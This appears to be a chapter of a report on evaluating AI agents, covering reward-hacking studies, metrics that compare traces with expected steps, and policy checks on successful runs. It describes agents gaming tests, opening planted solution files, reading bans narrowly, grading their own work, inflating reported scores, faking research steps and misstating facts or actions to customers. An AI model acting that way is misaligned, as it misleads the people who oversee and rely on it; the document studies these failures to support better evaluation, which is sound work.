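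A gap between test scores shows that something went wrong, but not whether the agent cheated. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by deliberately adding a loophole to each of 89 command-line tasks, in the form of a folder containing the solution and the grader's tests. A program records each time the agent opens one of those files, so nobody has to judge from the trace whether a hack took place.

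Roth and colleagues ran five agents on every task under five prompts. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files in 34.5% of runs. The rate fell to 15.9% with a vague request to avoid any "hacking vulnerability" and to 5.7% with a hint that the environment might contain an information leak. When instructed not to access solution or test files, it never opened them. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the files in 47.7% of runs with no warning, in 59.8% with the vague request, and in 16.3% even when the prompt named the folder and prohibited reading it.

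These rates understate total reward hacking because they miss any hack that doesn't involve the planted files. The rates without a warning may also overstate bad faith, since the note that Roth and colleagues put in the folder describes the files but doesn't forbid opening them. In one run without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. The watcher counts that as a hack, the same as copying the solution without disclosing it. Agents can also interpret an explicit ban too narrowly. GLM-5.2 ran the solution and test scripts, then reasoned that the prompt had banned reading the files but not running them.

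A model's cheating rate on one test of this kind is a poor guide to its rate on another. Roth and colleagues also tried four of the models on ImpossibleBench, where a model can pass only by cheating, and on EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking. Each model cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in ImpossibleBench and on at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 cheated the most often of the four in the planted-folder test and the least often on ImpossibleBench. A company that wants to know how often its agent cheats would learn more by planting a loophole in its own tasks than by reading a published rate.

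### When the agent produces its own evidence

In the cases so far, someone other than the agent ran the final check, but a research agent may choose the data, run the experiment and report the score itself. In September 2026, Huang and colleagues published a study in which 17 models each attempted 38 research tasks once. The prompt set a target score and neither allowed nor forbade gaming. A separate evaluator then read the whole trace and the submission, using automatic checks that recorded whether the agent had read the hidden answers, changed the grader or hard-coded an answer.

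The evaluator found hacks in 2.9% of runs on tasks that required a specific working product, such as a fast piece of code, and in 30.5% of runs on open-ended research tasks. Every model hacked at least three tasks. In one task, which required certifying a model's quality, every agent that ran it built its own evaluation and graded itself. Differences between tasks explained much more of the variation than differences between models, which suggests that a principal can do more by changing how it sets and checks the work than by switching models.

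Recomputing the result independently catches some hacks but not all. In a later part of the study, Huang and colleagues told the models that they could game the scorer. Twelve of them then reported a score of about 0.85 for a model that scored 0.46 on held-out data. Some other hacks passed the rerun on held-out data.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams whose members read and build on each other's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on such teams, with 20,111 agents, and wrote down each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. Their instructions were not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

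When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record that showed each teammate's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, before any agent had work to copy, 33% cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

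Rejecting the cheats gave limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. That is far below 94% but well above the 7% of agents working alone. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that the accepted label acts as permission and that the record also supplies a method. Rejection removes the permission, but the agent can still read working code for passing a test that legitimate code fails.

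Warnings from honest teammates reduced cheating if they came early. When the cheat had no label, a warning in the team's chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

These experiments put agents in an unusual position because honest work could never pass. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. The effect also varied by problem. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on one problem, but none of 3,055 did on a second. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

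A study from Meta found the same kind of spread, but with the models in a different order. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained small models until they hacked their tests, then showed the small models' passing code to other models as examples. After ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 84.9% of its submissions, the newer Claude Opus 5 in 17.4%, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Neither study supports a general ranking of developers, but in both, an agent's behaviour depended heavily on whose work it had seen, which testing the agent alone would not have revealed.

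### What each remedy changes, and what it costs

Held-out tests can keep an agent from benefiting when it games the visible tests, though they don't prevent the gaming. In SpecBench, choosing by held-out score would have kept the real compiler and discarded the table of answers. Somebody has to write these tests and keep them secret, and the agent can't learn from failing them. If the principal uses the same held-out tests to choose among many agents, the choice will favour agents that happen to do well on those tests, so the final estimate of the chosen agent's performance needs another set.

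Showing agents more tests is a less reliable substitute. When Zhao and colleagues showed agents tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. The researchers think richer tests help an agent that can do the work but lacked enough feedback, and can widen the gap when the work is too hard for it.

AI models can easily write extra tests, but many of those tests are wrong. In Rajan's study, 61.9% of the tests that a model wrote to block wrong patches also rejected the correct fix. Running each new test on a correct solution filters out these faulty tests. With that filter, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one set of training data.

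Isolating the grader has a clearer effect. *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) gave agents machine-learning tasks in a workspace where they could edit the program that computed their score. The agents tried to tamper with the program in about half of the runs. Locking it ended the tampering and made a typical run 25–31% longer. The lock did not protect the hidden answers, and only combining it with a separate defence for them blocked both routes. The trial covered three tasks and two models, so the rate of attempts may differ in other work, but a locked file should be just as hard to edit.

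Existing benchmarks can be repaired in a similar way. Wang and colleagues had BenchJack attack four benchmarks, patch the flaws it found and attack again. The share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and in two of the benchmarks it fell to zero within three rounds. However, they chose benchmarks without fatal design flaws, and BenchJack can only patch the flaws it finds.

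Running agents in a fresh environment, as Gui did, removes leftover answers, but Gui's agents still wasted time searching for them. Cutting off the network deprives honest agents of documentation they might need. Starting a fresh agent also seems to help. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rate was 39%. However, the new agent loses any useful context the notes leave out.

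Hu and colleagues' agents delivered fewer hacks when they or another agent reviewed the code, but the separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. Vaid's results suggest keeping cheats out of the shared record when a reviewer catches them, though he hasn't tested whether that stops them from spreading.

Plain instructions take almost no effort to write, and they cut GPT-5.6 Sol's use of the planted files by more than half even when they didn't say what to avoid. The instruction that named the kind of file ended it, but a principal can write such an instruction only for a loophole it knows about. A clear rule also didn't restrain most of Vaid's agents once they had seen an accepted cheat. Instructions are even weaker in training. When Hu and colleagues trained models with a grader that rewarded hacks, prompts that prohibited hacking delayed it and made it less common, but all four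 models still learned to hack.

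## Scoring an agent against expected steps

An outcome check judges only the result, even if no agent can game it. It doesn't show where a failed run went wrong, and it can't be applied until the result is known. A process metric can help with both problems by comparing the agent's trace with the steps that somebody expected. But it can also fail good work for taking a different route, as Anthropic found with fixed sequences of tool calls. This risk is much greater for some metrics than for others.

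### One good refund and one bad one

Leaving messages aside, suppose the reference is the four tool calls the shop expects in a refund: check the customer's identity, look up the order, open the policy and issue the refund. In one run, the agent opens the policy before looking up the order, then looks up the order again to confirm the amount. Neither change does any harm. In another run, the agent makes all four calls but checks the customer's identity only after issuing the refund, when the money may already have gone to a thief.

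Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* defines exact match as making only the reference calls, all of them, in the same order. In-order match also requires all the reference calls in that order but allows other calls in between. Any-order match requires only that all the reference calls appear somewhere in the run.

Other metrics give partial credit. *Agent WARPP* (2025), a paper on agents that follow set workflows, uses several. Recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made, and precision is the share of the agent's calls that match the reference. Another metric is the length of the longest list of calls that the run and the reference have in the same order, divided by the length of the reference. In the good run, this list could be the identity check, the order lookup and the refund, for a score of three out of four.

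A checklist is a list of yes/no questions about the run. The shop might ask whether the agent checked the customer's identity before paying, whether it read the policy before paying, and whether it refunded the amount on the order. For milestones, the shop might choose two states: the customer has been verified by the time the refund goes out, and the database shows the right refund.

| Metric | Good run | What cost the good run marks | Bad run |
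|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | The swap and the extra lookup | 0 |
| In-order match | 0 | The swap | 0 |
| Longest common list | 75% | The swap | 75% |
| Any-order match | 1 | Nothing | 1 |
| Recall | 100% | Nothing | 100% |
| Precision | 80% | The extra lookup | 100% |
| Checklist | 3 of 3 | Nothing | 2 of 3 |
| Milestones | 2 of 2 | Nothing | 1 of 2 |

None of the first six metrics scores the good run higher than the bad one, and precision scores it lower. The checklist and the milestones do better only because their author knew which order mattered and wrote it down.

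An author can try to loosen the sequence metrics instead. *AuditKIT* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation software that accepts references with several valid routes, which would allow the swap. But somebody has to list every route, and each extra lookup an agent might make adds more routes. *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on planning tool use, includes a metric that checks only whether each call may directly follow the one before it, given which tools depend on which. In the bad run, the refund directly follows the policy lookup, which looks fine, so such a check could miss the fault. The shop would do better to write the rule it cares about, "no refund before an identity check", which applies to every route.

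Metrics with similar names can have different rules. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers an "unordered" mode that requires exactly the same calls, in any sequence. It would reject the second lookup of the order, which Google Cloud's any-order match accepts.

Strict matching is still useful for regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't changed how the agent handles cases it used to handle well. Google recommends comparing tool calls with a reference for this purpose. When a match fails, developers can look at the run and decide whether the change matters.

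In a Google Cloud guide for companies, *The KPIs that actually matter for production AI agents*, Fateh and Liu (2026) go further. They suggest comparing the agent's initial plan with its log, and warn that a large deviation may be a sign of unstable reasoning. But the agent may also have deviated because it learned something. For example, an agent that opens the policy and finds that damage claims need a photograph ought to change its plan.

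### What an extra call should cost

Metrics differ in whether they penalize unnecessary calls. In *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* (2026), redundant calls lower an agent's precision. *T1-Bench* (2026) passes a run that reproduces every reference call, with its parameters and output, regardless of how many other calls the agent made. *Agent Seer* (2026) records tool overuse for diagnosis but leaves it out of the score.

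The right choice depends on what the extra call does. Looking up an order a second time costs the shop a fraction of a cent, while issuing a second refund costs it $40, yet both lower precision equally. The shop could calculate precision only over calls that change something, so that an unexpected refund would lower the score but an extra lookup wouldn't.

Metrics also differ in how much of a tool call they compare. The precision metric in *Agent WARPP* ignores parameters, so a refund of $400 would match an expected refund of $40. Comparing parameters catches that mistake but can also reject correct calls, because two web searches with different wording can find the same page.

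It is unclear how often graders fail good runs for leaving the expected route. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had experts review 496 runs from four tool-use benchmarks, and the experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92. One cause was "trajectory lock-in", in which a grader accepts only a particular path. But Vaghasiya and colleagues don't count those cases separately from cases with other causes, such as wrong answer keys.

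Some steps that seem to be missing were done but not recorded. If the logging software never recorded identity checks, every run will appear to have skipped them. Arora and colleagues' software marks such a step as unscored instead of giving it a zero.

### Twenty tasks with a checklist

Checklists suit longer work, for which nobody could write out one right sequence. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, wrote 133 yes/no questions for 20 research tasks. They took 15 tasks from GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, and wrote 5 new ones whose answers couldn't have leaked onto the web. An LLM judge read the whole trace and answered the questions. The simple score is the share of questions with a "yes". In the weighted score, each question counts in proportion to its importance:

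weighted score = (weights of the questions answered "yes") / (weights of all the questions)

One of the new tasks concerns a Formula One race in which the driver Kimi Räikkönen told his team to leave him alone. The agent has to find the next race and add up the points scored there by drivers older than 28. The checklist has 12 questions. Three cover whether the agent identified the original race, the next race, and the five drivers whose points counted. The other nine cover whether it used a suitable tool, such as a search engine, at a given step.

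GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 out of 100 even though it picked the wrong drivers and so got the answer wrong. GPT-4.1 got the answer right but scored 84. It missed only the last question, because it added up the five drivers' points itself instead of running code. The weights penalized doing a short sum without a tool about five times as heavily as choosing the wrong drivers. Without weights, an agent that missed any one of the 12 questions would score 92.

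Gritta and colleagues deliberately chose weights that penalise skipped tools more than faulty reasoning, to protect the integrity of the information an agent relies on. They leave other weightings to experts in each field. A company might well insist on a calculator for a drug dose, but the 84 looks more like a false rejection when the task involves five small numbers.

The third agent, o3-mini, scored 25. It never looked up the season's calendar, and it invented the next race and pretended to run code for the final sum. Over all 20 tasks, o3-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each gave eight correct answers, but o3-mini's weighted scores averaged about 40 on the new tasks and 44 on the GAIA tasks, compared with 80 and 70 for GPT-4.1-mini. A company that looked only at answers would not have seen that GPT-4.1-mini mostly did the research while o3-mini often faked it.

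Twenty tasks are too few to show how closely compliance and accuracy are correlated in general, and all three models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about today's agents. The study's most widely applicable advice is to read the runs in which an agent does well on the checklist but gets the answer wrong, or the reverse. The cause may be a shortcut, a badly written question or a good route that nobody had thought of.

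### Milestones leave the route open

The three questions about facts in the Formula One checklist are milestones. An agent can reach the one about which race came next by using a calendar, a news report or the previous race's results page. The questions about tools are narrower. An agent that goes straight to the right page without searching fails one of them, although Gritta and colleagues note that a company might choose to forgive this.

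Someone still has to find milestones that every good run reaches. "The agent has opened the refund policy" is a poor milestone if the policy's text is already in the agent's instructions. "The agent has established that the refund is allowed" is better, but harder for a program to detect.

Software can sometimes record milestones automatically. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), Chung, Byun and colleagues built ten imitation websites that log a series of clicks and keystrokes as a meaningful action, such as "opened this product's page". They measure exploration by checking whether the last item an agent opened before committing to a choice was the right one. The agent can reach that item by searching, filtering or browsing.

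### A perfect result with a score of 0.38

Some process scores rate the quality of every step, which makes them sensitive to detours. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, tested 21 models on 320 tasks in areas such as finance, travel and law. For each turn of a run, an LLM judge gives marks between 0 and 1 for goal alignment (g), efficiency (e), use of information (i) and checking of results (v), following a set of criteria for that task. The turn's score is

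g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

and the run's process score is the average over its turns. Because g multiplies everything else, a turn in pursuit of the wrong goal scores badly however well the agent carries it out.

Process scores had a correlation of 0.47 with success, so they account for only about a fifth of the variation in success (0.47² ≈ 0.22). The four kinds of marks correlated more strongly with one another, at 0.49 to 0.67 across 13,641 trials. Some of the link with success would exist even if good steps did nothing for results, because hard tasks and weak models lower both process scores and success.

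In one run, an agent got a perfect result but a process score of 0.38. From turn 5 to turn 12, it made searches that the judge considered irrelevant, then came across the answer. Wu and colleagues call this a lucky pass. They argue that an agent exploring sensibly would have refined its strategy, whereas this one kept repeating itself and its goal alignment stayed at about 0.3.

Whether the detour was a fault depends on why the principal is asking. The searches took time and money, and if the agent found the answer by luck, it may not find it next time. But the searches had no side effects, and the result was perfect. A judge given the task's criteria can also identify irrelevant searches more easily than an agent that hasn't yet found the answer. Running the task many more times would help show whether runs with long detours fail more often. If they do, the low score is a useful warning;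 otherwise, the detour only took extra time and money.

Wu and colleagues' published pass rates can't settle this question, because a run passes only if it scores at least 0.75 on outcome and at least 0.60 on process. The process threshold has a large effect on pass rates. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 had almost the same average outcome score (0.69 and 0.68), but Doubao, with an average process score of 0.54, passed 43.2% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, while DeepSeek, with an average of 0.45, passed only 18.9%.

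The efficiency criteria also penalise some harmless habits. In a task where the agent compares three files of sales records, it earns top marks for reading all three in one call. If it reads them one at a time over three turns, it gets about half marks, though its report could be identical. Under similar criteria, looking up the order a second time in the refund run might gain marks for checking but lose them for efficiency, which has twice the weight of checking.

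A training experiment gives better evidence that the score measures something useful. Wu and colleagues trained three models on 5,000 runs each, all with correct results. The largest model's average outcome score after training was 0.55 when they picked the runs at random and 0.64 when they picked those with the highest process scores. The two smaller models gained about as much. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of detours from that of the score's other components. It also used the score only to choose examples, whereas a model trained directly on such a score could learn to inflate it.

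### Counting turns, tokens and tool calls

Activity counts are the easiest process metrics to compute because they need no reference and no judge. Companies that ranked their staff by token use treated higher counts as better, but developers of agents more often prefer lower ones. *Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens*, for example, treats fewer turns as higher efficiency.

Data from a competition for agents that do industrial maintenance seem to support the developers. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026), in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge*, compared 56 runs and found that every measure of activity had a negative correlation with success:

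| Measure | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Tokens | −0.39 |
| Steps | −0.36 |
| Calls to the model | −0.36 |
| Variety of tools used | −0.43 |

Patel and colleagues wanted to know whether their LLM judge favoured long-winded runs, and these figures suggest it didn't. The figures don't show that an agent would succeed more often if it did less, because harder tasks take more work and agents fail at them more often.

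Suppose that on an easy task, runs of 5 steps succeed 80% of the time and runs of 10 steps succeed 90% of the time. On a hard task, runs of 20 steps succeed 10% of the time and runs of 40 steps 20%. Longer runs do better on both tasks. But in a pool with equal numbers of all four kinds, runs of up to 10 steps succeed 85% of the time and longer ones 15%, so shorter runs appear more likely to succeed.

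The tasks in the competition varied enough for this to matter. Average token use per run ranged from 20,000 to 373,000, depending on the task. Agents never completed the task that used the most tokens, which asked them to group several years of repairs to a chiller. They also never completed the one that used the fewest, because they declined to act. The correlations don't adjust for the task, and every entry used LLaMA-3-70B, an old model.

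Comparing runs of the same task removes differences in difficulty, but the length of a run can still be misleading. In the Formula One task, GPT-4.1 used over 400,000 tokens and succeeded. GPT-4.1-mini used 750,000 and failed, while o3-mini failed after a much shorter run because it had skipped the research. A run that is much longer or shorter than usual for its task is worth checking.

Fateh and Liu recommend comparing agents by cost per successful task, which is the cost per run divided by the success rate. An agent that costs $0.10 per run and succeeds half the time costs $0.20 per success. Unnecessary steps count against an agent only by the money they cost, so a few cents of wasted searching can't outweigh a correct result.

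### Finding where a run failed

Step scores are most useful for telling failures apart. The three smallest agents that Chung and colleagues tested had almost the same success rates, but not for the same reasons:

| Agent | Success | Found the right item | Finished the task after finding it | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |
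| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |

UI-TARS was the best of the three at finding the item but the worst at finishing the task. A developer would want to improve its last steps, while GUI-Owl needs more work on searching.

Chung and colleagues also compared failed and successful runs of the same task to find the last state they had in common. The failing agent's next action is a good candidate for the decisive mistake. Agents most often went wrong by opening the wrong item's page. Some instead finished too early or carried on after they should have finished.

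*Failure Broadens, Success Sharpens* divides tool use into stages for a similar purpose. It measures separately whether the agent found the right tools, called them and gave them the right parameters. An agent that never finds the refund tool has a different problem from one that refunds the wrong order, although both fail to issue the correct refund.

An imperfect reference does less harm when developers use it to find problems than when a company uses it to choose an agent. Chung and colleagues compare agents' skills with those in the shortest valid solution, while acknowledging that other solutions exist. If such a comparison flags a harmless detour, a developer loses a few minutes reading the trace, but a company that relies on it to decide which agent to deploy may reject the better one.

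### When the result isn't known yet

Gritta and colleagues argue that a checklist can remain useful when a research question has no answer yet or has an answer that changes, because the steps of research recur from one task to the next. Suppose a company asks an agent which of two suppliers is less likely to go bankrupt in the next five years. The company can't grade the answer for years, but it can immediately check whether the agent opened both suppliers' latest accounts, whether the figures in its report match them, and whether it looked for pending lawsuits.

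A high score on those questions is evidence that the agent worked carefully, but not that its forecast is correct. GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 and still gave a wrong answer, and Arora and colleagues warn that following a reference doesn't by itself show that an agent succeeded. The company can also test the checklist on older cases by giving agents only the documents available five years ago and comparing their forecasts with what happened. If runs that checked for lawsuits predicted bankruptcies no better than runs that didn't, the company has no reason to keep deducting marks for skipping that step.

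## Checking whether successful runs broke the rules

A checklist lowers the agent's score for each expected step it skips. A rule check is less strict because it tests only the conditions that every acceptable run must meet, and the agent can do the task in any way that meets them. In the kettle refund, the agent must check who is asking before it pays, describe the policy correctly, report only what it has done, and refund the amount shown on the order.

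These checks are most useful on runs that have already passed an outcome check, because only the trace can reveal a corrupt success.

### From a written policy to checks

The author of the checks first splits the policy into single clauses, each of which is either true or false of a run. For the shop, these might be:

| Clause | Evidence | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Check the customer's identity before any refund | A successful identity check, earlier in the log than the refund | Program |
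| Refund at most $100 per order | The sum of all refunds on the order | Program |
| Refund only to the original card or store credit | The refund's destination and the order's payment record | Program |
| Get the customer's agreement first | Her messages before the refund | LLM judge or person |
| Promise nothing the policy doesn't offer | The agent's messages and the policy | LLM judge or person |

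A language model can write much of the code. In an example from *interwhen* (2026), a model writes a short function that checks a rule about where refunds may go, and the function runs whenever the agent tries to cancel an order. The model writes it once, before the agent's first run, so this takes little compute. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) stores each coded rule with the policy sentence it enforces. When a run fails, a reader can see which sentence the agent broke and whether the code matches it. In three of the paper's rules, the code doesn't quite match the sentence.

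Clauses that require a look-up need more care, because an agent can often find the same fact in several ways. Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, give the example of an airline that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. A customer says she booked this morning, and the agent cancels without looking up the date. If she is telling the truth, the database ends up correct. Their program detects such cases in three steps:

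1. It finds each tool call that changed data.
2. It runs the code that enforces the policy for that call, and notes every fact the code has to look up.
3. It searches the earlier part of the trace for that look-up, or for any other that returns the same fact, such as a list of all the customer's bookings.

If the program finds no such look-up, the call counts as a near miss. Across six models, 8–17% of the successful runs that changed data contained a near miss. The search code has to be accurate. One model wrote a version that made no mistakes on about 400 hand-labelled runs, while another model's version raised many false alarms because it missed look-ups that were there.

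Checking other clauses requires reading the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy concern procedure, such as getting consent or looking something up first. A program that reads only the details of a tool call can't check whether the customer agreed to it. Kang and colleagues tried an LLM checker that had to approve each change before it took effect. When they hid the conversation from the checker, the agent failed all 104 runs in which it should have changed a booking.

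Some rules apply to a whole run and not to any single step. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical purchasing agent that may spend up to $100 at a time and $250 a day. Three $90 purchases are each within the first limit, but their $270 total exceeds the second. Two $75 refunds on one order would likewise each fall under a $100 limit, so the shop's check adds them up. Checking a daily limit would require adding up refunds across runs.

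Like outcome checks, rule checks need to be tested on runs known to be good or bad. *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) reports that a program for labelling τ-bench runs matched tool calls to their results by ID. Most runs used the same ID more than once, so the program paired some actions with the wrong results. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes an LLM checker that was given only the first 800 characters of each tool result. In one retail run, the order's status began at character 950, so the checker could not confirm it and kept rejecting a legitimate change.

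### Four comparisons within a run

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), from the travel-technology company Amadeus, sets out the fullest scheme of this kind. It divides an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and communicating, then compares them with the policy, the tools' results and each other. The examples below come from runs that received full marks for their outcome.

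- **Policy compliance** compares the agent's actions with the policy. One agent tried to put a refund on the travel certificate the customer had chosen. When the system refused, it switched to her gift card without asking, although the policy requires her consent.
- **Policy faithfulness** compares what the agent says about the policy with its text. An agent told a customer about a 48-hour free cancellation window that doesn't exist.
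- **Execution consistency** compares what the agent says it does with the log. Several customers agreed to a transfer to a human colleague that the agent then never made.
- **Data faithfulness** compares the facts the agent reports with what its tools returned. An agent told a customer that her flight left at 5 p.m., when the tool had given 23:00.

A single run can fail several of these checks. In one run, Mistral-Large-3 told a customer that an upgrade would cost $69. He agreed, and the agent charged him $209. The task required the upgrade, so the database matched the expected result.

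In another, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. GPT-5 looked up her membership, which was "regular", but described her as a Gold member when it handed the case to a human colleague. That colleague might well have given her compensation she wasn't entitled to. The benchmark checked only that the agent had looked her up and had not changed the database.

### One breach sets the score to zero

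Cao and colleagues add two checks on how the agent treats the customer. Intent adherence means respecting her stated wishes, and question fulfilment means answering each direct question or explaining why not. All six checks give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, as does the benchmark's own verdict on success. The gated score multiplies them:

gated score = success × policy compliance × policy faithfulness × execution consistency × data faithfulness × intent adherence × question fulfilment

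A run therefore scores 1 only if it succeeds and passes every check. The formula must include success because an agent that does nothing breaks few rules. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), on tasks that forbid certain actions, agents avoided all of those actions in 91.2% of trials but met all of the tasks' requirements in only 66.8%.

Cao and colleagues ran three models from 2025 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, with four trials of each task. GPT-5 was the judge for all six checks and received the policy, the task's correct answer and the whole transcript.

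| | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes | All four trials succeed | All four succeed, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Airline** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| **Retail** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% | 0.31 | 0.04 |
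| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% | 0.46 | 0.03 |

In retail, Mistral scores higher than Kimi on success alone but lower once the checks apply. Its data faithfulness was 0.59, against 0.91 for Kimi, so a shop choosing between them by outcome would pick the model that more often misinforms its customers.

The models also failed in different ways. In the airline tasks, 78% of Kimi's violations were misstatements or breaches of the policy. Mistral most often got facts wrong, such as prices and flight details. GPT-5's violations were spread more evenly across types. In 19% of them, its actions didn't match its words, such as when it promised a transfer that it never made. The figure was 15% for Mistral and 2% for Kimi.

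### How far to trust the 27–78%

Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that the judge had marked as corrupt successes and confirmed 94–95% of them for each model. This is good evidence that the judge rarely flagged a violation that hadn't occurred in those runs. But they report no comparable reading of the successes that the judge had passed, so the number of violations it missed is unknown, and the true share of corrupt successes could be higher than the table shows.

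This gap matters more because GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as its competitors'. If it judged its own runs more leniently, it would have missed violations in them, and the hand check couldn't detect missed violations. GPT-5's lead may be real, since it also had the highest success rate before any judging. Using a second judge from another developer would have been an easy way to test for leniency.

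Some of the faults lie with the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes agreed to a change and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to act. In one such run, GPT-5 correctly refused to cancel or change a ticket, then offered a new booking for $186, which the policy allowed. The customer accepted and ended the conversation. The run got full marks because the database hadn't changed, but would have got none if the agent had made the booking. The judge marked the run down for not making the booking and, more fairly, for trying to transfer a customer who had refused a transfer.

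A similar accident helped Mistral. It offered to upgrade the whole family for $1,197, which was the price for only one of the three passengers. The correct outcome was to change nothing, and that happened only because the conversation ended before the agent could act.

People find policy compliance hard to judge, too. Im had two people independently label 120 runs on τ²-bench, and they agreed on compliance in 65% of them. After a meeting to settle the criterion, they agreed in 74% of the runs. None of the automatic graders in the main comparison did better than a rule that calls every run compliant.

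It was much easier to detect when the agent had changed data but should have refused, which happened in 11 of the runs. A program that compared only whether the task called for a change and whether the agent made one caught all 11. An LLM judge based on the small model GPT-4.1-mini passed all 11, even when given the policy. The much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, also given the policy, caught all 11 but failed 40 of 55 fully correct runs. The program needed advance information on which tasks called for a change, and it couldn't check whether an expected change was correct. Still, the result supports using code to check every clause that code can settle. Im recommends rewriting policies clause by clause to make this possible, and separately marking the parts that are open to interpretation.

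### Which breaches matter

The gated score treats all violations alike, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that charges $140 too much gets the same zero as one that leaves a question unanswered. They counted policy compliance failures in only 50 of the 131 runs they read. The others contained only wrong statements, unkept promises or neglected requests. Some of those are serious, since a customer who believes a false departure time may waste six hours at an airport. Still, a principal would want to know which kind of failure occurred.

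*Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) studies AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's instructions. The same language model extracted the rules and judged the agent's runs against them. From the instructions for an airline task, it extracted 68 rules about what the agent may say and 36 about the order of its actions. Of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation.

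This is less serious than it sounds. In 449 of the 723 violations across all of Claude's runs, successful or not, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message. The instructions forbid this, and it could matter if the shop's software can't handle such messages, but most customers would never notice.

Counting violations could also lead a company to choose the wrong agent. OpenAI's o4-mini never broke that formatting rule, and it scored 80.6 out of 100 for following the rules on order, against 59.2 for Claude. But it was the only one of the three models tested that changed customers' accounts without checking who the customers were. It did this seven times, which would be worse for a shop than hundreds of badly formatted messages.

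Sharma and colleagues ask how a designer should separate instructions that an agent must obey from those that are only advice. In one run, the agent worked out that $248 + $259 = $507 without the calculator it had been told to use. The sum is right, so the breach did no harm, but the same habit could produce a wrong refund in another run. The principal is in the best position to decide which instructions are binding, and should do so before seeing any scores. It can treat an instruction as binding if it would reject a run with a correct outcome on learning that the agent had broken that instruction. The shop would reject a run for a skipped identity check or a false statement about the price, but not for a stray remark that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", which AgentPex also marked down.

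AgentPex doesn't check only for broken rules. It lowered one agent's score for not looking up two reservations again after cancelling them. That requirement came from a plan the model had predicted for the task, so it is an expected step, and checking for it risks rejecting good work. The tool can also penalise one mistake twice if the model puts the same instruction in two groups of rules. A small hand check found no false alarms among 13 reported violations, but it covered only telecom tasks and one kind of rule.

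Another choice is whether to count failed attempts to break a rule. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) counts only forbidden changes that took effect, and logs those that the system refused. If the shop's refund tool blocks a $150 refund, nobody has lost money, so a score meant to measure harm can ignore the attempt. The shop should still record it, because it shows what the agent might do if the limit failed.

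These choices partly explain why published rates of rule-breaking differ so much. Rabinovich and colleagues' 8–17% covers only cases where an agent changed data without first making a required look-up. Yu counted only tool calls that a coded rule forbids, and reports that most of a small model's successful runs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents under attack, were already free of such calls. The studies also used different models and tasks, so their definitions don't explain the whole difference. But a figure such as "83% of successes broke a rule" means little without a list of the rules checked.

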